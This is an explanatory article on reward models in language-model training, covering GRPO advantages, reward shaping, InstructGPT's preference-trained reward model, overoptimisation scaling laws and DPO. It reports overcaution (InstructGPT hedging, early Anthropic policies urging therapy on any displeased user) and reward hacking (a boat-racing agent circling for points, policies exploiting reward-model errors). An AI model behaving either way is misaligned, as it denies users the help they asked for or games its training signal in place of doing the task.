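# Reward models in the training of large language models

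## How a reward changes a language model

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in an enormous body of existing text. This stage, called pre-training, gives the model wide knowledge and fluent language, but doesn't make it reliably follow instructions or answer correctly. Developers then usually train it to imitate a smaller set of well-written answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

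A reward model is a grader that is itself a trained model. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) dates the first large-scale use of reinforcement learning on language models to InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI system whose reward model learned from human preferences. This approach is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). But the learning procedure doesn't require a trained grader. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a check of correctness, often an ordinary program that compares an answer with the known solution.

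Imitation requires good examples to copy, but reinforcement learning can train a language model from a score alone. The score comes only after the whole answer is finished. If a checker marks a 2,000-token solution wrong, the score doesn't show which tokens should have been different or provide a corrected version to copy.

### The training loop

Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, describes a loop that nearly all of these systems share. With the comparison among several attempts that has become common since, one round goes like this:

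1. The trainer draws a prompt from a large stock, say a mathematics problem.
2. The policy, which is the language model in training, attempts it several times. Each complete attempt is a rollout. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so the rollouts differ.
3. The grader returns a reward for each rollout.
4. The trainer compares each reward with a baseline, roughly what the policy tends to score on that prompt. The difference is the advantage.
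5. An optimiser adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

The loop then repeats with new rollouts from the slightly changed model, for thousands or even millions of batches. Because the grader only supplies a number, it can be a ten-line script or a second large language model. The policy also changes throughout training, so a trained grader gradually has to score kinds of answers that were not in its own training data.

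### What training maximises

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) gives the standard objective, which in slightly shortened notation is

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $x$ is a prompt, $y$ a rollout, $\pi$ the policy and $R(x,y)$ the reward. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over training prompts and the rollouts the policy writes for them. The second term is the KL penalty, a deduction for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ, and $\beta$ sets the deduction per unit of divergence.

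Trainers often estimate the divergence token by token. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.2, the log-probabilities differ by $\log 3$, about 1.1. With $\beta$ at 0.04, the penalty for that token is about 0.044.

This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities add up to 1. So at the optimum each answer has its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Take two answers that are equally likely under the reference model, one with reward 1 and one with reward 0. At $\beta=0.5$ the optimal policy writes the first about 7 times as often as the second; at $\beta=0.1$, about 22,000 times as often. Two answers with the same reward keep whatever ratio they had before. (Real training runs stop well short of the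 exact optimum, but this is where they are heading.)

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty is usually added because a policy trained on a learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Staying near the reference model keeps the policy's output close to the sort of text that the reward model can score meaningfully.

Researchers disagree about whether to keep the KL penalty. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) cites several projects that got better results with $\beta$ at zero. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* mentions RLVR methods that drop the term to allow larger shifts, but also work in which a carefully designed KL term improved both reasoning and stability. The choice of grader probably explains part of the disagreement, since a program that compares final answers has fewer errors to exploit than a trained model, which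 makes the penalty less useful. The drawback of dropping the penalty is that a policy that repeats one correct answer then scores as well as one that keeps its variety.

### From a number to a change in the weights

The objective sets a target but gives no recipe for reaching it. The standard recipe is the policy gradient, which needs nothing from the grader except its numbers:

$$\Delta\theta\;\propto\;\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$$

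$\theta$ is the model's weights, $\Delta\theta$ is the change the trainer makes to them, and $\propto$ means "proportional to". $G$ is the number of rollouts on prompt $x$, $y_i$ is the $i$-th rollout, and $A_i$ is its advantage. $\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ writes that rollout. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ of its logarithm gives the direction in which changing the weights raises this probability fastest. The formula multiplies this direction by the advantage, so a larger advantage moves the weights further and a negative one moves them the opposite way.

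The baseline hidden inside $A_i$ deserves a word. Suppose that every reward on some prompt lies between 7 and 8. If the trainer used raw rewards, every rollout would push its own probability up, the 7s nearly as hard as the 8s, and the useful difference would drown in sampling noise. Subtracting a baseline removes the common part. It also leaves the average update as it was, because the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1 whatever the weights are:

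$$\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

A constant times zero is still zero.

Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026) point out in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* that when the only reward comes at the end, this scheme gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. The decisive step of a proof gets as much credit as the filler around it. The method still works because filler appears in both good and bad rollouts, so the updates to it roughly cancel over many rollouts, but it assigns credit imprecisely on long tasks.

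### GRPO, with eight rollouts

The baseline has to come from somewhere. PPO, the algorithm behind InstructGPT, trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict it. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek dropped that network. Its replacement, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, takes the other rollouts on the same prompt as the yardstick:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

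where $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$ and std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread.

Suppose the policy attempts a problem eight times, and a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two attempts are correct, the mean reward is 0.25, so the correct attempts are 0.75 above the mean and the wrong ones are 0.25 below it. The average squared distance from the mean is $(2\times0.5625+6\times0.0625)/8=0.1875$, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433\approx+1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433\approx-0.58$. The eight advantages add up to zero. If only one attempt had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, so training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one.

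Now let all eight attempts fail. The mean is 0, every reward equals the mean, and every advantage is 0. If all eight succeed, the mean is 1 and the same thing happens. Either way the reward teaches the model nothing from that prompt. (A KL term, where there is one, can still pull the weights back towards the reference model.)

Unanimous groups are common. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the rollouts in a group of $G$ all succeed or all fail with probability $p^G+(1-p)^G$. With eight rollouts, this is less than 1% at $p=0.5$ but 66% at $p=0.05$. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, applied the formula to Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. With groups of eight, 44% of the prompts would yield no signal, and even with groups of 64, 17% would yield none.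 These rates describe one fixed model, not a training run, but the formula applies to any policy, and the useful prompts are the ones the policy solves only some of the time.

Two popular variants of GRPO change this part of the algorithm. DAPO samples extra prompts and discards groups in which every response got the same reward. Dr. GRPO stops dividing by the standard deviation, because that division gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts. Bay and Yearick compared them in a simulation with 6,000 one-parameter policies. On the prompts that started out hardest, GRPO reached a success rate of 0.99 and Dr. GRPO 0.88, while DAPO was fastest but needed 3.5 times as much sampling. The simulation is fairly good evidence for the arithmetic but provides little evidence about which variant suits a real language model.

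The full GRPO update also has a safeguard from PPO that keeps a single lucky batch from changing the model very much. It takes the ratio of each token's probability under the new weights to its probability when the policy generated the rollout, and removes the incentive to push that ratio further once it is too far from 1.

In the original trial of GRPO, DeepSeek used about 144,000 questions, 64 rollouts per question and a $\beta$ of 0.04. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on the competition problems in MATH. A trained reward model graded the rollouts, although GRPO is now closely associated with automatic answer checking.

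### The kinds of grader

The training loop works with any source of numbers, so developers mostly choose a grader based on what they have available and what the task allows. A rule-based check computes the reward without a trained model, by comparing answers or running tests. A scalar reward model outputs a single number and no reasoning. To build one, developers usually take a language model, replace the part that predicts tokens with one that outputs a score, and fit it to labelled examples, most often pairs of answers in which somebody preferred one. The statistical formula for fitting these pairs is the Bradley–Terry model. A generative reward model is a language model that writes an assessment first and derives the score from it. A rubric is a list of written criteria, often weighted, and needs a grader to apply it, normally a generative reward model.

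The table draws mainly on Yang and colleagues and on Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*.

| Grader | What it needs | What it can judge |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based check | A reference answer, a test suite or a format specification | Final answers in mathematics, whether code passes its tests, required formats. Not the quality of the reasoning, and nothing that lacks a known answer or test |
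| Scalar reward model | Many labelled answers or comparisons, from people or from other models | Helpfulness, tone and correctness in answers that resemble its training data. Often unreliable on new topics, difficulty levels or formats |
| Generative reward model | A capable language model, and the computing power to write an assessment of every rollout | A wide range of tasks, including reasoning without a reference answer. Prone to favour long answers, and weaker on complex facts |
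| Rubric with a model to apply it | Written criteria, sometimes a fresh list for each prompt | Open-ended answers, one criterion at a time. Blind to whatever the list omits |

Liu and colleagues conclude that generative reward models generally outperform scalar ones but take more compute to run and are harder to train. They also report a strong correlation between how well a language model reasons and how well it grades. If that correlation holds, graders should improve along with the models they train.

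Developers also choose where in the rollout to apply the reward. An outcome reward scores the final result, and a process reward scores individual steps. Liu and colleagues find that process reward models are better than outcome reward models at picking the best of several finished solutions. As a training signal they are no better, even though scoring steps seems to address the equal-credit problem. Liu and colleagues suspect the cause is noisy scores, since labelled steps are scarce.

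### Reward shaping

Reward shaping adds terms to the task reward to guide learning, such as penalties for length or bonuses for partial progress when most rollouts fail. Training then maximises the sum of the task reward and the added terms, so the policy it favours may not be the best one for the task.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides by Klassen (2016), gives an example in which a cyclist loses 1 point for every move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To speed up learning, a designer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction. A move forward now earns a net 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the cyclist gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back, and can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm observed this behaviour in a simulation in 1998. Their cyclist received a reward for riding towards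 the goal but no penalty for riding away, and it rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

The cure is to charge for moving back exactly what moving forward pays. Ng, Harada and Russell turned this into a theorem in 1999, which Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, restates. Assign to every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, which expresses how promising the state is. On each step from $s$ to the next state $s'$, add

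$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the reward, where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. Whatever the choice of $\Phi$, as long as it stays fixed, the optimal policies with the extra term are exactly the optimal policies without it. And no other form of step-by-step bonus carries this guarantee in every environment without further assumptions.

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and trainers nearly always set $\gamma$ to 1. Add up the shaping terms over a rollout of $T$ steps, and each potential in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The sum telescopes:

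$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

Here $s_0$ is the prompt and $s_T$ is the finished rollout. If the designer sets the potential of every finished rollout to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends only on the prompt, so it doesn't change the ranking of policies.

In the example with eight rollouts, let $\Phi$ estimate the chance that a partial solution ends in the right answer, and let it start at 0.3. One rollout makes a good move (0.3 to 0.6), then a blunder (0.6 to 0.1), then ends (0.1 to 0). Its shaping terms are +0.3, −0.5 and −0.1, which add up to −0.3. Every other rollout on the prompt has the same total, because $\Phi$ always starts at 0.3 and ends at 0. The two correct rollouts now score 0.7 and the six wrong ones −0.3, so the mean drops from 0.25 to −0.05. GRPO subtracts the mean, which leaves the same distances as before, 0.75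 and −0.25, so the advantages don't change.

So if the trainer sums up each rollout before computing advantages, this kind of shaping is safe but has no effect. This depends on setting the final potential to zero. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) shows that, in the finite case, when rollouts can end at different potentials, the difference stays in the total, and maximising the shaped reward is no longer the same as maximising the original. Some researchers deliberately give up that guarantee to keep the guidance that shaping provides. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) does not set the final potential to zero, because all failed attempts would then get the same total and the learner would have no lasting hint about which one came closer.

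The other way to benefit from shaping is to credit each term to the step that produced it. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) gives a two-token example in which credits of +1 and −1 sum to zero but still raise the probability of the first token and lower that of the second. Because terms that sum to zero can now change the update, a zero total is no longer evidence that shaping is harmless.

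Wang (2026) reports a severe case in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. He trained agents on tasks such as ALFWorld, a text-based household game, and gave them a small bonus whenever their predictions of the next observation improved. The bonuses telescoped to at most 0.1 per attempt, against 10 for completing the task. All eleven runs that kept the bonus under GRPO's ordinary normalisation collapsed; in the household game, prediction accuracy approached 100% while task success fell to about zero. The potential depended on the policy's own predictions, which puts it outside the theorem, but the main cause of the collapse was the division by the standard deviation. In groups where every attempt failed, the bonuses accounted for much of the remaining difference in reward, and the division scaled that difference up to full size. Cutting the bonus to a tenth did not help, but removing the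 division restored performance to the level of training without the bonus.

A length penalty can change which policy is optimal, so it is not potential-based shaping in the sense of the theorem. Yang and colleagues list response length among the common targets of shaping and say that shaping in general leaves the optimal policy more or less unchanged, but a per-token penalty doesn't fit that description. With a penalty of 0.0001 per token, correct answers of 500 and 2,000 tokens earn 0.95 and 0.80 instead of 1, and the best policy now writes the shorter one. The accumulated penalty could be treated as a potential that falls with every token, but its final value would then differ between rollouts, and forcing that value to zero would cancel the whole penalty at the last token. A penalty also creates a training signal in groups whose answers would otherwise all get the same reward. If eight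 correct answers differ only in length, and four score 0.99 and four 0.98, GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1, and the model learns only brevity from that prompt. Developers may well want shorter answers, but brevity is then part of the training objective.

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. In a well-known case that Yang and colleagues recount, an agent in a boat-racing game kept circling a small area to collect the same items instead of finishing the race.

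## Learning a reward from human comparisons: InstructGPT

Customers asked for a piece of writing in 46% of the prompts that OpenAI collected from them for InstructGPT, and for ideas in 11%. A program can't check responses to such requests against a known answer. OpenAI therefore paid people to compare responses, and trained a reward model to predict which response they would prefer.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how this worked. They started from GPT-3, OpenAI's pre-trained model of 2020, and hired about 40 contractors as labellers after a screening test. Training had three stages:

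1. Labellers wrote good answers to prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts, most of which the labellers had also written.
2. For about 33,000 prompts, mostly from customers, labellers ranked between four and nine model answers from best to worst. OpenAI trained the reward model on these rankings.
3. The policy answered about 31,000 customer prompts and trained on the reward model's scores. This stage needed no labels.

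A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. When OpenAI shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass over the data, because each answer appeared in several pairs. Keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch prevented this and meant the model had to process each answer only once.

OpenAI trained policies with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters, all with the same 6-billion-parameter reward model. A 175-billion-parameter reward model could sometimes fit the comparisons better, but its training was less stable and it took far more compute to run.

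### From choices to scores

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, links choices to scores. It assumes that each answer has a score $r$ and that people choose between two answers with probabilities proportional to $e^r$. For answers $y_1$ and $y_2$ to a prompt $x$,

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

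Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(x,y_1)}$ gives the second form, and $\sigma$ is the name for this function of the difference. If the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, the difference is 1, and $1/(1+e^{-1})=0.73$, so the model predicts that people prefer the first answer 73% of the time. The prediction is 50% for a difference of 0 and 95% for a difference of 3.

Nobody observes the scores, only the choices. The reward model $r_\phi$, with weights $\phi$, therefore has to find scores that make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is a product of terms like the one above. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and changing the sign turns it into a loss to minimise:

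$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w)-r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the other one. Suppose the reward model again gives the scores 1.5 and 0.5. If the labeller preferred the higher-scoring answer, the loss is $-\log 0.73=0.31$; if not, it is $-\log 0.27=1.31$. The slope of the loss determines how strongly training changes the score difference. It is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second, so a pair that the model ranks wrongly has a larger effect on training.

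The loss depends only on the difference between two scores on the same prompt, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change it, even if that amount varies from prompt to prompt. An answer that scores 2 on one prompt is therefore not necessarily better than an answer that scores 1 on another. The comparisons also can't fix a zero point, so OpenAI set one by shifting the scores until the labellers' demonstrations averaged 0. The zero point doesn't affect the policy in the exact solution of the training objective, because adding a constant to every reward on a prompt multiplies the weight of every answer by the same factor, and dividing by $Z(x)$ cancels that factor.

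Comparisons also avoid a problem with absolute marks, which is that labellers use the scale differently. One labeller's 4 out of 7 may mean the same as a more generous colleague's 6, and a reward model trained on the marks would have to learn these habits as well as the quality of the answers. When one person ranks several answers to the same prompt, a general tendency to mark high or low affects all of them equally and doesn't change the ranking. OpenAI's labellers also gave marks from 1 to 7, but OpenAI trained the reward model on the rankings. The drawback of a comparison is that it shows which answer is better but not whether either is good.

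### How good the reward model was

The labellers who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and those in a separate group did so 77.3% of the time. OpenAI tested whether the reward model had merely learned the tastes of particular labellers by dividing them into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. The models predicted the new group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups they had trained on. They therefore generalised quite well, and predicted a labeller's choice about as accurately as another labeller's choice would have.

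There was probably room for improvement, though. Suppose that labellers' opinions on each pair of answers are split in a fixed proportion, and that two labellers agree 72.6% of the time. A grader that always sided with the majority would then match a labeller's choice between 73% and 84% of the time. It would be 73% if all the disagreement came from pairs on which labellers were evenly split, and 84% if the disagreement were spread evenly over all pairs.

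### Training the policy with PPO

The last stage used proximal policy optimization (PPO). A value network predicts PPO's baseline by updating an estimate of the final reward as the text grows, so a token that raises this estimate gets a positive advantage. OpenAI made the value network by copying the reward model and training the copy further.

The safeguard that GRPO took over from PPO is the clip in the expression that PPO maximises for each token:

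$$\min\big(\rho A,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

Here $A$ is the advantage, $\rho$ is the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one, and clip keeps $\rho$ between the two limits. OpenAI set $\varepsilon$ to 0.2. If a token's old probability was 0.30 and its advantage is positive, the expression grows until the new probability reaches 0.36 and then stays flat, so that batch can't raise it any further. If the advantage is negative, the expression is flat below 0.24. The run used 256,000 rollouts in 500 batches of 512, with a KL coefficient $\beta$ of 0.02.

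In early runs, the policy got worse at some standard tests, including reading comprehension. OpenAI reversed most of this decline by mixing ordinary next-token prediction on GPT-3's pre-training text into reinforcement learning. Raising the KL coefficient was much less effective, as it substantially lowered the reward and never fully restored the test results.

Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to follow instructions. They even preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The largest InstructGPT model also won 73% of comparisons with a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned only on the demonstrations. This result is a better measure of the reward model's contribution, because part of the gain over GPT-3 came from imitating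 the demonstrations. Training the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the computing power used to pre-train GPT-3.

The policy also exaggerated some of the behaviours that labellers had been told to reward. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict it accurately and listed factors that might matter. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that this happens partly because they told labellers to reward humility about what one knows, and the reward model could have learned from this to reward hedging.

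### Too much of a good reward

Overoptimisation occurs when a policy exploits its reward model's errors so much that its answers get worse. Measuring it requires many human judgements at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by using a reward model in place of human judges.

The researchers took InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one. On 90,000 of these comparisons they trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised answers against a proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

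They optimised in two ways. One was PPO, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy's weights alone, draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. For both they measured how far the resulting answers had moved from the original policy by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence. In both cases the gold score rose and later fell while the proxy score kept rising, and two simple curves fitted the gold score well:

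$$R_{\mathrm{bon}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.) A curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-$n$ the slope is $\alpha-2\beta d$, which is zero at $d=\alpha/2\beta$. For reinforcement learning, the product rule gives $\alpha-\beta\log d-\beta$, which is zero when $\log d=\alpha/\beta-1$. Putting these values back into the curves gives the heights:

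| | Best-of-$n$ | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta\,e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | $\alpha/\beta$, twice the peak distance | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$, about 2.7 times the peak distance |

With reinforcement learning, as the proxies grew, $\alpha$ stayed nearly constant and $\beta$ shrank. The distance $d$ at which the true reward peaks grows exponentially with $\alpha/\beta$, so raising this ratio from 3 to 4 moves the peak from $d=7.4$ to $d=20$. Gao and colleagues think $\alpha$ partly reflects ordinary noise in the proxy, which makes the true gain smaller than the predicted one. They attribute $\beta$ mostly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For instance, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy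 may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ curve from data with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. The reinforcement learning curve can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance, but not the gold score, so it had about the same effect as stopping the run earlier. The researchers warn that this may depend on the settings of the run, but the result gives some support to leaving the penalty out. The larger limitation is that the experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model's labels, and can't detect cases where those labels depart from what people really want.

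Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how the curve depends on the amount of comparison data, which had been unclear. The best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution lies roughly $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the average, and $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ different answers. From this they prove that the best achievable gain grows only as $\sqrt{\log M}$, and that the largest useful KL divergence grows as $\log M$. By that formula, increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the best achievable gain by only about 40%. In their experiment, which used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of up to 4 billion, the $\sqrt{\log M}$ formula fitted well. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well, but $\sqrt{M}$ did not. They selected or reweighted finished answers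 from a fixed model, so the result still needs testing in policy training.

Performance can also fall almost from the start of training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained with GRPO on legal questions. Between steps 15 and 45 of 476, the proxy reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, the answers were longer and contained more citations and legal phrases, and accuracy on a larger test set was 43 percentage points below its starting level. This was a single run with its own proxy, so it doesn't refute the curves, but the initial improvement they describe is evidently not guaranteed.

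### Refreshing the reward model

If the trouble comes from answers that the reward model wasn't trained on, an obvious remedy is to train it on some of them. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic did this roughly every week. Anthropic had crowdworkers compare answers from its best policy, added the comparisons to the existing data, and trained a new reward model and a new policy.

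They had first confirmed the problem by splitting their comparisons in half, training a reward model on each half, and training policies against one while scoring them with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. This is weaker evidence than a gold model provides, since both reward models may share the same errors, but the comparisons came from real people.

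To test the weekly updates, Bai and colleagues trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with identical settings and the same number of comparisons, about 44,000. For one policy, all the comparisons came from early models. For the other, a third came from early models, a third from answers picked by an early reward model, and a third from the refreshed policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the benefit did not come only from having more data.

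Fresh comparisons don't help if they ask the wrong question. To collect data on harmful requests, Anthropic had crowdworkers choose the *more* harmful of two answers. The reward model thereby learned what to avoid, but hardly ever saw what a thoughtful reply looks like. Some early policies recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure at all. Anthropic partly fixed this by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help. (OpenAI ran into a related problem in a released product, the GPT-4o update of 2025.)

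The curve for reinforcement learning gives an idea of what refreshing could achieve at best. Divide a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, and suppose that every round follows the same curve and that the distances add up. The gold reward is then

$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\Big)=d\,\big(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k\big)$$

which peaks $k$ times as far out as before and $k$ times as high. Practice is less generous. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds with a gold model as the judge. Overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but for most variants the gains tailed off after the third, and a little overoptimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far, as Anthropic had done, worked much better than using only the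 latest ones. Their policy had just 410 million parameters, so the number of useful rounds may well be different for large models.

### Is a separate reward model necessary?

There is a serious case that the reward model and rollouts are unnecessary. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can train the policy directly on the comparisons without either. Their method, DPO, follows from two formulas that InstructGPT's approach already relies on.

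Start with the exact solution of the training objective, $\pi^*=\frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the KL coefficient again. Take logarithms and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

Every reward function can thus be read off from the policy that is optimal for it. The awkward part is $Z(x)$, a sum over all possible answers that nobody can compute. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards on the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels:

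$$P(y_w\succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Finally, put the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of the unknown optimum, and choose its weights so that the labellers' choices become as probable as possible:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

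This is the reward model's loss with the policy's own log-probabilities as the scores. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the other, the implied scores are $0.1\times\log 2=0.07$ and −0.07, which predicts a 53% preference. To predict 73%, the policy must shift the ratio between the two answers' probabilities by a factor of about 22,000, the same as in the earlier example with $\beta$ at 0.1. For an answer of a few hundred tokens, this takes only a small change in the probability of each token.

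In the original experiments, which used models of up to 6 billion parameters, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries of forum posts to human-written ones 61% of the time, and PPO's 57% of the time. DPO also needs much less compute, because it has no reward model or value network and skips the slow step of generating rollouts.

Overoptimisation also occurs without a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that DPO and similar methods get worse when the policy moves too far from the reference model. Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fits these methods' win rates, although a simple parabola in $d$ fits about as well.

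DPO also has a weakness that PPO lacks, because the DPO loss involves only the answers in the data. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (2024) illustrates this with three possible answers, A, B and C. Labellers have preferred A to B, and nobody has judged C, which the reference model never writes. A policy that writes A 10% of the time, B never and C 90% of the time minimises the DPO loss, since the loss depends only on the ratio between the probabilities of A and B. PPO would not settle on this policy, because the KL penalty for writing C is infinite. If the reference model does occasionally write C, PPO has a further advantage, because C will turn up among the rollouts and the reward model will score it.

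*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) describes this happening in a small practical task where a language model adjusts sound settings and must follow a strict output format. DPO training with a low KL coefficient broke the format, but GRPO training preserved it because any rollout that broke the format immediately received a reward of −1.

The most useful study of the two methods is *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which trained a 13-billion-parameter model with both methods on each of five datasets of comparisons. PPO scored higher with every dataset, but by only 0.7 points on average over a broad set of tests. It scored 2.9 points higher than DPO in programming, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. The choice of data mattered far more. With DPO alone, the average score ranged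 from 51.5 with the worst dataset to 61.0 with the best. Replacing the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 53% to 58%, but raised the overall average by only 0.6 points.

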